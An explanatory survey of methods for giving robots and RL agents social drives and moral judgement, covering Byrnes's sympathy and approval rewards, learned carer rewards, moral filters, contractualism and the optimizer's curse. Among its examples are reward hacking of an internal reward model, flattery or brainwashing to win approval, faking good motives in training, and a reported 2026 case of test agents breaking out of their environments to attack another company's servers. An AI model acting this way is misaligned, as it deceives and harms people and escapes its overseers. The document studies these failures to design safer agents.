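Here e is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, a is the level of arousal, and f is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. With invented numbers, a friend who scalds her hand might have an e of −5. If a is 0.8, the observer gets a punishment of −4. If a stranger who makes little impression gets the same burn, a might be 0.2 and the punishment only −1. If an enemy gets the burn and a is 0.8 again, the result is +4, so the observer enjoys it.

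The second step keeps the drive working when the person is out of sight. In Byrnes's example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has gone behind the sofa. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by closing her eyes. The predictor extends the punishment itself to the thought of a hidden spider, so she keeps avoiding it. Similarly, a person can get a reward just from realising that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment, which most RL agents can't do.

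The neuron groups in this circuit are hypothetical, and the theory would be hard to refute. One reader suggested recording people's facial muscles while they alternately admired and condemned the same rival, and testing whether stage fright grows with the number of faces looking at the speaker. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle much, because he could easily explain either result. The many everyday examples he accounts for are therefore only weak evidence that the brain has this circuit. But someone building a robot only needs the circuit to work in the robot, whether or not the brain has it.

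Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want her to be happy | Approval Reward: you want her to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want her to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

### What Sympathy Reward would do

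Sympathy Reward would give the robot a reason to prevent kinds of pain its builder never thought of. But the reward depends on the robot's impression of how a person is doing, and the robot can change that impression without helping her. People often do this too, most simply by looking away from a suffering friend. Byrnes adds that people may also stop seeing the sufferer as a person, decide that she is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that she is fine. A robot that turned its camera away whenever its owner cried could get more reward than one that stayed and failed to console her.

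Byrnes thinks the harder question is why anyone keeps looking. His answer is partly that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, which involves Approval Reward, and partly that anxiety holds their attention involuntarily. A robot with only Sympathy Reward would have neither the desire to see itself as compassionate nor the anxiety.

The drive can also respond to things that don't need help. Byrnes gives teddy bears as an example, and he thinks the same thing happened when the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot. A robot with this fault might let a child's dinner burn because it was comforting her doll.

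Even a robot that judged people's feelings perfectly could cause trouble. It might help one person at another's expense, or make someone feel better now and worse later. Anyone who could act upset could manipulate it. It would also have an incentive to interrupt people who were struggling with something they found worthwhile, or to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes the extreme case, in which a very powerful agent straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin.

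### What Approval Reward would add

Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this. It makes people want their friends to like them, to credit them with helping and not to blame them for harm. Because the circuit also responds to thoughts, imagined approval can be rewarding, and someone may care how she would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Byrnes thinks pride, self-image and respect for other people's wishes come from Approval Reward. For example, most people would not drug an unhappy friend without her consent, even if they were sure it would cheer her up.

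The drive doesn't determine which behaviour people approve of. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader pointed out that Approval Reward could keep people enforcing a norm but could hardly have started it, especially in harmless matters such as clothes. Byrnes suggested that social patterns first arise from other causes. If so, a robot with this drive would tend to pick up the norms of the people around it, and could learn to take pride in cruelty if its household admired it.

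The agent could also learn to seek approval dishonestly. A robot that wanted immediate approval would flatter its owner, while one that wanted approval in the long run might brainwash her. The builder could choose whose approval counted but would have much less control over how the robot got it, because approval would reward seeming honest as much as being honest.

Byrnes sees a possible way around this. His example is Bob, who is proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admired were connoisseurs. Or he may have loved the taste, come to admire others who shared his enthusiasm, and then taken pride in being like them. Byrnes hopes that an agent with a built-in dislike of confusion could similarly come to admire people who understand things and explain them clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He explains his own scruples about honesty the same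 way, though he is still unsure about some of the details. He also admits that the method is convoluted, and that nobody who knew only about algorithms would think of it.

The two drives would have to be balanced. An extremely weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, and an extremely strong one makes the agent pursue pleasure whatever the consequences, so Byrnes argues that some strength in between should be useful without overwhelming everything else. But the drive might become dangerous at a lower strength than it needs to make the agent helpful. Even an agent that respected social norms might slowly change them until people accepted what it wanted, perhaps without planning to. Byrnes hopes that an agent with enough foresight would notice this pattern and object to it.

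### Learning a carer's rewards

Children also learn values from their caregivers. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) asked how such values could last once the caregiver is gone, since an RL agent normally stops doing what no longer earns a reward.

The agent moved around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, and had 20 steps per episode. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045. Whenever the agent reached the green square, a simulated carer gave it a reward of 0.4, and the grid was then rearranged at random. Ignoring discounting, reaching a green square four steps away therefore earned the agent a net reward of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the carer present and −0.18 without the carer.

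After 6,000 episodes, the carer left. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square. The researchers gave another agent a second network, an internal social reward model, which had learned to predict the carer's rewards from the state and the action. Its total reward was

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the carer's reward, and R_i is the internal model's prediction of the carer's reward. P is 1 when the carer is present and 0 otherwise, so the prediction replaces the carer's reward after she leaves. An agent with this reward kept reaching the green square as often as one whose carer stayed.

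The researchers also tested whether the internal rewards would help the agent learn a harder task. They trained agents with one obstacle and a carer, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no carer for another 6,000 episodes. Agents that learned from their internal rewards did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the carer left. The agents using internal rewards did not differ significantly from agents that still had the carer's real rewards, but ten runs of each kind could have been too few to detect a modest difference. This was a fairly easy test of whether a value generalises, because the extra obstacles changed the route but not what the carer wanted.

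The internal model needed plenty of feedback. Each doubling of the number of rewards it learned from cut its error about tenfold. When the researchers gave it only a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward but reached the green square less often, because it had learned to go round in loops for which the faulty model gave high rewards. This is reward hacking (also called specification gaming) of a reward function inside the agent.

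In a final experiment, the carer rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder always blocked that player's path, so the agent had to pick it up and move it. After 2,400 episodes, the carer left. The ordinary agent stopped helping, while the one with the internal model kept helping in new grids.

This is a small demonstration that helpful behaviour can continue after the person who rewarded it has gone. The agent's reward depended on where the other player was, not on how the player felt, so the result doesn't show sympathy. If the carer had rewarded the agent for trapping the player, it would presumably have kept doing that. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out a subtler risk. A carer might naturally praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, and the agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal.

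They also suggest when a learner is ready to leave its carer. If B(n) is the benefit of an internal model trained on n pieces of feedback, and C(n) is the cost of that feedback, the learner is ready when

∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

At that point, the downsides of one more piece of feedback outweigh its benefits. The formula is harder to apply to a robot because its builder can't easily estimate the benefit of preventing mistakes the robot hasn't made yet.

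Something like this internalisation happens in people. Psychologists at USC Dornsife found that people came to care more about someone when that person's joy had become linked to their own rewards. The effect was subtle, but it lasted after the rewards stopped.

### Knowing and caring

One could still ask whether those people cared about the other person or about feeling good. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) contrasts two answers. La Rochefoucauld, a French writer, held that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. Batson hypothesizes that empathic concern, which includes sympathy and compassion, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare.

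If a robot wanted only to be rid of the unpleasant signal it got when its owner cried, it would leave the room if it easily could, whereas a robot that wanted her to feel better would stay. In Byrnes's theory, a reward makes whatever concept was active just before it seem good as an end in itself, so the robot could come to want "she feels better" without wanting the reward. But "I can't see her crying" might also be active just before the relief, and the robot could learn to want that instead.

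In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, draws a related distinction between knowing that an action is harmful and caring about it. He says that a system knows if the fact is represented somewhere inside it, and cares if the fact changes what it does. His example is from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their separate environments. About 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, that lasted several days. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another urged it to continue, and it did. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a person.

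Zador argues that we can learn from brains, where a few drives keep lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Hunger, for example, contains no knowledge of shops, money or cooking, yet a hungry person will use all three to get a meal. If Zador is right, a builder might not need to write down everything a good robot should do. She would need to give it a few drives that reliably direct how it uses what it knows.

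The agents probably had the concept of harm, so the incident is good evidence that knowing isn't enough. But it doesn't show that a built-in drive would have stopped them. By Zador's definition, the agent that objected did care slightly, since its objection held it back until another agent pressed it. Human drives can also fail. Hunger strikers override hunger, and dieters quiet it with food that has almost no calories. A clever agent might similarly find a way to satisfy a drive to help people without helping them.

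### Which human motives to leave out

Human social drives also produce spite, favouritism and a desire for status, so Byrnes doesn't want to copy them all. In the formula above, a builder could fix f at +1 so that the agent never treated anyone as an enemy or enjoyed anyone's suffering. He thinks such an agent could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

An agent without spite might fail to recognise it in others, because the circuit works by briefly reproducing the other person's feeling. Byrnes suggests that builders may need to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or find a workaround.

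Holding f constant wouldn't prevent favouritism, because a would still vary. If the robot found its owner much more important than her guests, it might snatch a chair from an elderly visitor to save the owner from standing for a minute. Holding f constant also wouldn't remove the desire for status. That desire comes partly from Approval Reward, which a builder can't delete without losing the pride in honesty that Byrnes wants from it.

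The useful drives are also hard to write in code. Byrnes sets out three requirements:

- The agent needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can identify. It could have similar emotions itself, or programmers could let it watch a great many videos and then look for the concepts in its network. Byrnes leans towards the second.
- It has to use these concepts when it thinks about people. Programmers could use ordinary software that detects faces and speech, and reward the agent for paying attention to people.
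- The resulting thoughts have to trigger the rewards. Videos might be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live people who react to what the agent does.

Programmers who look for emotions in the network must still decide whether to keep correcting the agent's reactions with new examples, which risks over-sculpting, or to stop, which risks under-sculpting. Byrnes is uncomfortable with both options but leans towards continued correction, partly because people's values also develop that way.

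### When nobody can stand up to the agent

People develop their social instincts in human bodies, at human speed, among others who can punish them. Byrnes takes seriously the pessimistic view that honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A far more capable agent might know that nobody could ever find out, so this thought would not deter it.

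Byrnes replies that fear of exposure doesn't fully explain his own behaviour. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and hardly worries about annoying people when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct, and that such pride could survive great power if the agent's builders set it up properly. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

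One man's account of his own motives is weak evidence of what would happen to an agent that thinks much faster than everyone around it, and Lee still governed people who could have opposed him. Regardless, an agent restrained only by fear of exposure would be dangerous, because it would wait until it had a plan that couldn't fail.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with quite alien motives can be safe if it behaves well whenever it has the chance to do something dangerous. This makes the builder's job easier, since a robot could refuse to touch the carving knife without feeling anything about it. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives happened to permit, or pretend to have the right motives during training.

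### Byrnes's verdicts on his two plans

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes wrote that both of his approaches had "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". His main concern about giving value to a chosen concept was that the agent would keep learning and meet situations the concept no longer fitted. He was also uneasy because no agent with such a motivation system had ever existed. His main concern about social drives was the balance of power. The drives might work as intended only if the agent ran at human speed in a human society permanently, not just during training.

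By July 2026, he favoured social drives and was much more pessimistic about the alternative. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he prefers the agent that takes pride in working out the truth. It could read every book and website but not change them, and would tell people how they might protect themselves from other, more dangerous AIs. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the others are worse. People might not believe the agent, or it might learn to say what they wanted to hear. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape and act on its own.

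In the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes still expects the main danger to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, which he considers different from large language models and more powerful. A year earlier, he had guessed that language models would level off before they became a new intelligent species that could run the world. Their progress on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 shows no sign of levelling off. If language models become such a species first, builders will have less use for a circuit that starts with a blank network, because their systems will already have concepts of human feelings. The training of those systems will also resemble Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learned model of a carer's rewards, as the two researchers point out.

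## Adding moral rules and moral judgement

A robot with social drives such as sympathy still has to choose when it can't make everyone happy. Suppose it is serving coffee at its owner's party and a guest asks to skip the queue. Its social drives give it reasons both to help that guest and to avoid annoying the others. People settle such cases with moral rules and moral judgement, and developers have tried to give agents both.

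Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, place attempts to build morality into agents on a scale, from rules written by a programmer to morality learned from human behaviour or text without a stated principle. Written rules are easy to inspect, but nobody can define "harm" for every situation, and rules can conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck because moving either way brings it closer to breaking a law, endangering the people who depend on it. Learned morality covers more situations but offers no guarantees. Tennant and colleagues favour mixtures, in which people choose the principle and the agent learns how to act on it.

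### Forbidding an action or making it costly

Suppose the robot values taking a guest's plate now at 10 and waiting until she has finished at 7. A builder could change its choice in three ways:

- A filter removes "take the plate" from the list of options, so the robot waits whatever the values are.
- A moral term in the reward makes taking the plate less valuable. With a penalty of 2 the robot still takes it, because 8 is more than 7. With a penalty of 5 it waits.
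- Reasoning about the case lets the robot work out whether she would mind. If she has put on her coat, it can take the plate.

Tennant and colleagues describe a normative supervisor, a filter that uses logic to check the agent's possible actions against a set of norms. If no action complies fully, the supervisor applies a looser standard so that the agent can still act. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. The training method kept the ethical objective separate from the task and worked whatever the size of the punishment, so the builder no longer has to choose between a punishment of 2 and one of 5. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a later version with two value functions, one for expected reward and one for the expected number of violations.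 A builder could have such an agent minimise violations first and use reward only to break ties.

When norms conflict, somebody has to rank them. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built 98 small dilemmas to test agents on ranked norms. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. The researchers score a choice by averaging how well it meets each norm, with weights that grow steeply up the ranking:

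weight of a norm = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference that counts. With two norms and β at 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1, which gives these scores:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if "don't push anyone" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

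Under the first ranking, lowering the chance of a push by one percentage point adds 200 × 0.01 = 2 to the weighted total, while saving everyone on the tracks adds only 1. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent tragic dilemmas, in which two norms matter equally.

In the classic trolley dilemma, where a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one, an agent trained with only the task reward scored 0.037, worse than the 0.297 for random moves. An agent that had to keep its moral violations under a fixed limit scored 0.890, and one with a moral penalty in its reward scored 0.935. The penalty gave the best result in all fourteen main comparisons, although setting it well required experts.

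### A conscience learned from a comic strip

Programmers had labelled every wrong in those dilemmas, but a household robot would also need to recognise unlabelled ones. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) trained a language classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. A normative prior is a model of socially acceptable behaviour that is learned beforehand and used to steer an agent.

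Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to steer agents in three small text games. One method changed the reward:

R = R_game × (L_good − L_bad)

L_good and L_bad are the classifier's scores for the action being acceptable and unacceptable. A simpler version multiplied the reward by L_good alone. A third method, policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and instead multiplied the agent's preference for each action by the difference between L_good and L_bad just before the agent chose.

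In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the shortest solution involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An ordinary agent learned to do that. The agents with changed rewards almost always took the longer, peaceful route, and the policy-shaped agent usually did too. In another game, a post office clerk earns points by stamping forms and misses a chance to earn points whenever it helps somebody. Only the policy-shaped agent often helped, and it earned about 40% of the highest score. The agents with changed rewards probably helped less partly because their formula multiplies points by a moral score, and helping earned no points, so its reward stayed at zero.

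The classifier judged actions in these games poorly. On average, its ratings leaned towards acceptable for shooting the robbers and making fun of others, and towards unacceptable for walking north. It was also sensitive to wording. The researchers used three descriptions of each action, written by members of the public. With two of the three sets of descriptions, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with the other it mixed peaceful and violent ones. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a normative prior can steer an agent than that this particular prior was a good one.

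### Score against harm

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested an artificial conscience in much richer games. Students spent six months reading the source code of 25 text adventures from the 1980s, marking every morally important event and rating its severity from 1 to 3. The researchers found that the games often reward bad behaviour. In playthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

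The conscience was a language model trained to recognise everyday wrongs. If its score for an action passed a threshold, the agent subtracted 10 from the action's value, which almost amounted to a ban. The researchers also tried putting a penalty of 0.5 in the reward instead:

| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
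| Penalty when choosing | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty when choosing, with the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and the students' labels nearly eliminated the harm. The penalty in the reward worked less well, but its advantage is that it can depend on an action's actual consequences.

The agents completed less than 4% of the games and rarely reached a point where progress required harm, so the apparent lack of a trade-off is limited evidence that none exists. The experts finished the games and did more harm in total, but much less per percentage point of progress (0.14, compared with 0.52 for the agent with the conscience).

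The trade-off is clearer in a later set of games called MACHIAVELLI, where agents get further. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steered agents that had already finished training. At each step they mixed the agent's probabilities with those of a classifier that favoured harmless actions:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

α sets how much the classifier influences the agent's choices, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (the classifier makes every choice). The table covers ten games. Violations and power-seeking are relative to an agent that acts at random, which scores 100.

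| Agent | Share of points earned | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 88 |
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that steering produced the fewest violations and needs no retraining. But the conscience added during training looks like the better trade-off, because it removed most of the excess violations and lowered the score by two percentage points. Moderate steering removed slightly more violations but lost nearly half the score. Steering did work well against a chosen vice, reducing killing from 162 to 50 with α at 1.

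Suppressing one wrong can encourage another. When killing fell, deception tended to rise, and vice versa, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. The researchers also reversed the steering on agents trained with a conscience, which brought deception and killing close to their original levels. This suggests that if an owner can easily adjust her robot's morals, she can remove them just as easily.

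### Rewards that encode a moral theory

A builder can also calculate the moral reward from an explicit theory. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) did this with a language model that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

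Their deontological reward, based on duty, punishes the agent for defecting against a partner who cooperated on the previous move. Their utilitarian reward, based on consequences, is the two players' combined payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. With a partner who always defects, the utilitarian agent keeps cooperating because a total of 4 beats 2, even though it gets nothing itself. The deontological agent is free to defect, since it has no duty to a partner who didn't cooperate.

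Training with these rewards taught the model moral strategies and could make it unlearn a selfish one. Some strategies carried over to other simple games, but the utilitarian one sometimes generalised badly. This may be because a model can do well in the prisoner's dilemma by learning to cooperate without learning to add up the payoffs. That habit fails in a game where cooperating doesn't give the highest total.

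Work on adding moral rules and judgement was still needed in 2025, despite general training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in similar games set in moral scenarios, and no model consistently acted morally when doing wrong brought a higher payoff. Models often responded to an opponent's bad behaviour by behaving badly themselves.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) objected that the games Tennant and colleagues used for testing were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a principle. An and Du used 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, and rewarded a small model for its reasoning as well as its choice. On dilemmas it had not seen, its agreement with utilitarianism rose by 0.757 and with deontology by 0.450, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, another language model had decided which choice each theory recommended, so the small model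 learned the other model's version of the theories.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) returned to the prisoner's dilemma to separate the two kinds of reward. Some models received the game's payoff plus a moral reward for the action:

R = R_game + 0.5 × R_action

For others, a grade for the written reasoning replaced R_action. A language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4, based partly on its consistency with duty and partly on whether it supported the action. The researchers had not checked these grades against people's moral judgements. Rewarding the reasoning also risks teaching a model to write whatever earns a high grade.

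Agents can also learn moral preferences by copying examples, without rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best moves for two imaginary players and trained GPT-4o to copy them. One player was selfish, and the other gave some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

The position paper *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining fixed moral rewards with reward models learned from people's preferences. Fixed rewards require few resources and are transparent, but they are simple and can't adapt to different users. Learned rewards can adapt, but it is hard to see which values they contain. For example, a household robot might have a fixed penalty for deceiving guests and learn from the family whether shoes are allowed on the carpet.

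### Learning how much other people count

The utilitarian reward counts both players equally, but most people give more weight to their own children than to strangers. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child could learn such weights by watching others.

Suppose a girl sees her father give up his seat on a bus. Standing costs him 2, and the seat is worth 5 to a stranger. If he gives the stranger's welfare a weight of w, he gains 5w − 2 by standing. Assuming that he is noisily rational, the probability that he stands is

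P(stands) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(5w − 2)))

The probability of this act is 0.27 if w is 0.2 and 0.88 if w is 0.8. If the girl starts out thinking the two weights are equally likely, seeing one such act raises her probability that w is 0.8 to 0.77, and seeing a second raises it to 0.91.

The model is hierarchical, so the weight on each person depends on broader principles such as kinship and group membership. The girl therefore learns something about how her father would treat people neither of them has met. In the model, she sets her own weights by moving them towards those of people she cares about and trying to make them consistent with her own attachments. If she becomes fond of someone from a group her family looks down on, she may come to give the whole group more weight. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used simulations to show how values could change this way within a few generations.

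A robot using this model as a prior would need far fewer examples than one using a list of approved actions, because one weight affects many choices. But a robot that learned its weights from its owner would also learn her favouritism, and might serve her friends before her husband's colleagues.

### What people would agree to

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from what the affected people would accept. Contractualism is the view that people should follow the terms they would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since that is rarely possible, Levine and colleagues want AI systems to use the kinds of shortcuts people use:

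- A rule stores the result of earlier bargains, so nobody has to negotiate again.
- Universalisation considers what would happen if everyone felt free to act in a certain way.
- Virtual bargaining simulates the negotiation that the people in this particular case would have.
- Agreed welfare weights let the agent add up gains and losses without simulating a negotiation.

They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement x with the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains:

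benefit(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Δuᵢ is how much better off person i is than with no cooperation. The product of these gains, unlike their sum, is zero if anyone gains nothing. The agent should choose the method of thinking with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of using it. This is difficult because the choice depends on the utility scale. Doubling every utility multiplies the product for five people by 32 but leaves the cost of thinking unchanged.

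In the coffee queue, four guests are waiting when a fifth asks to go first because she needs a glass of water to take a tablet for a migraine. Going first is worth 6 to her, and each of the others would lose 0.25. Later, another guest makes the same request because he hates waiting. Going first is also worth 6 to him, but he wants an elaborate coffee, so each of the other four would lose 1.

A fixed rule, "serve people in order", forbids both. Adding up the outcomes allows both, since the totals, 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 − 4 = 2, are positive.

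To make a contractualist judgement, the robot can consider what the five guests would have agreed to beforehand. Suppose any of them could be the one with a migraine. Under the arrangement "urgent, quick requests go first", each can expect a gain of 6/5 − (4/5 × 0.25) = 1 compared with strict order, so all would accept it. But if everyone knows that the impatient guest is always the same person, his four companions would refuse, because they would lose 1 each time and get nothing back.

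| Request | Fixed rule | Sum of outcomes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water for a migraine | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Coffee for the impatient guest | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

The impatient guest could still offer to wash everyone's cups. If this were a benefit of 1.2 to each of the others and a burden of 3 to him, the whole deal would leave him 3 better off and each of them 0.2 better off, so they could agree to it.

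The contractualist answer depends heavily on what the guests know about themselves. If none of them knew who would be impatient, each would expect to gain 6/5 − 4/5 = 0.4 from letting that person through, and they would agree to it. If only one guest ever had migraines, the others would gain nothing by letting her go first, so she would have to wait under a strict test of mutual benefit. Levine and colleagues mention another standard, under which the terms must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. That would help her, since a short delay is a weak complaint compared with a migraine, but somebody then has to decide what is reasonable.

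Levine and colleagues tested the approach on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. In half the cases, the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to use rules were quick but did poorly on the second half. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both halves but wrote the most text. Models that chose a method for each case were usually accurate and wrote an intermediate amount. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based those for the harder cases on what a simulated bargain would produce, so the result mainly shows that models can carry out the method.

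Models may not use this tradition unprompted. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely used contractarianism, the branch that starts from self-interested bargaining, on their own. Even when told to use only contractarianism, they switched to another moral theory at 43% of their reasoning steps.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead expresses the bargaining in formal logic. The program builds arguments from the reasons each affected person could raise, and keeps factual questions separate from moral ones. A guest could then see whether the robot had misjudged her migraine or had given it too little weight. But the framework gives a single verdict and can't yet handle the chain of decisions an RL agent faces.

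### Whose morality, and why follow it

All the methods that learn from people face Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because a perfect model of how people judge would reproduce their mistakes. A model trained on the judgements of a town that kept slaves would have classified slavery as acceptable, especially if the training data left out the slaves' own judgements.

Al Nahian and colleagues accept this limit and aim only for behaviour that a particular society considers normal. That aim is reasonable for table manners, but not for practices such as slavery, which some societies have considered normal. Contractualists reply that they adopt fair agreement as a moral premise, rather than derive it from people's judgements, and use psychology to find efficient ways of approximating it. This answers Hume's objection, but it gives people who reject the premise no reason to accept the conclusions.

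Their standard also needs a fair starting point. If four housemates already make a fifth do all the washing-up, a rota would leave the four worse off, so they would never agree to it if gains were measured from the present arrangement. Levine and colleagues measure gains from a situation without cooperation, which would avoid this problem. But choosing a baseline is a moral judgement that data about the household cannot supply.

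Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that RL research has sidelined useful philosophy, and they turn to it for clearer criteria for when an agent's behaviour counts as moral. An agent that avoids stealing because it expects a penalty behaves like one that avoids stealing because the property belongs to someone else, but it loses its reason not to steal if the penalty is removed.

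The second objection is that cultures disagree about morality. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel describes several candidate goals for AI, including the greatest happiness, principles that everyone could rationally will as universal law, and doing what people direct. Tennant and colleagues (2023) leave the choice open and treat the values as parts that can be swapped.

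*Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) shows one way to make an agent's moral values interchangeable. The researchers trained five language-model agents, each on a different moral value, and another model that combined their answers according to a user's moral profile. A family that cares more about loyalty could then get a different robot from a family that cares more about fairness. This works less well when the family's guests have another profile, or when a user's values permit serious harm. Levine and colleagues would let owners steer their agents only within limits that other affected people would accept. People can often agree on such limits without sharing values, much as guests from different religions can agree on a menu. Someone still has to decide who counts as affected, and some of those affected, such as pets, can't negotiate.

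A learned prior also reflects the views of whoever produced its data. For example, Gallant was a model child by the standards of Western society when the comic strip appeared. The students who labelled the Jiminy Cricket games marked an action as morally important if any of several ethical traditions would consider it so. This includes more views but doesn't settle how to weigh them. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using their labels in deployed systems.

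The usual reply is that a builder can replace the classifier with one trained on another society's stories, but Al Nahian and colleagues note that such collections are scarce. They also note that someone could make their agent behave badly by reversing the classifier's output. A hand-written rule carries its author's views too, but guests can read "serve people in order" and object to it, while the same view would be harder for them to find in a classifier's weights.

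## Planning with an imperfect model and testing the agent

A robot chooses the plan that its world model and value function rate highest, whatever concepts, drives and moral rules it has. If the recordings it learned from never showed a tall stack of plates falling, carrying all the dishes in one trip will look like the quickest way to clear the table. Researchers call it model exploitation when an agent chooses a plan because its world model wrongly predicts that the plan will go well. This can happen without the robot looking for mistakes in its model, because a search for highly rated plans can also find plans that are rated highly by mistake.

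### How a search finds the errors

Suppose the robot compares several ways of clearing the table, all of which are really worth 0. Its rating of each plan is off by a random amount, independent of the others, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to zero over all the plans, but the robot picks the plan with the highest rating, which usually has a large positive error:

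| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, where the project with the best forecast tends to do worse than forecast. The effect is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, because a much better option can rank first without being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the effect is weaker in this case when they corrected some of their figures.

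Overrating does no harm in this example because every plan is equally good. It does harm when the model is less accurate about bad plans than about good ones, which is likely if people have mostly shown the robot sensible behaviour. Suppose there are ten familiar plans worth 1, with rating errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a thousand strange plans worth −1, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The best familiar plan will get a rating of about 1.15 and the best strange one about 2.2, so the robot will usually choose a plan worth −1. If it compared only ten strange plans, the best of them would get about 0.5, and the robot would usually choose a familiar one. A more powerful planner that compares more plans can therefore do worse with the same model.

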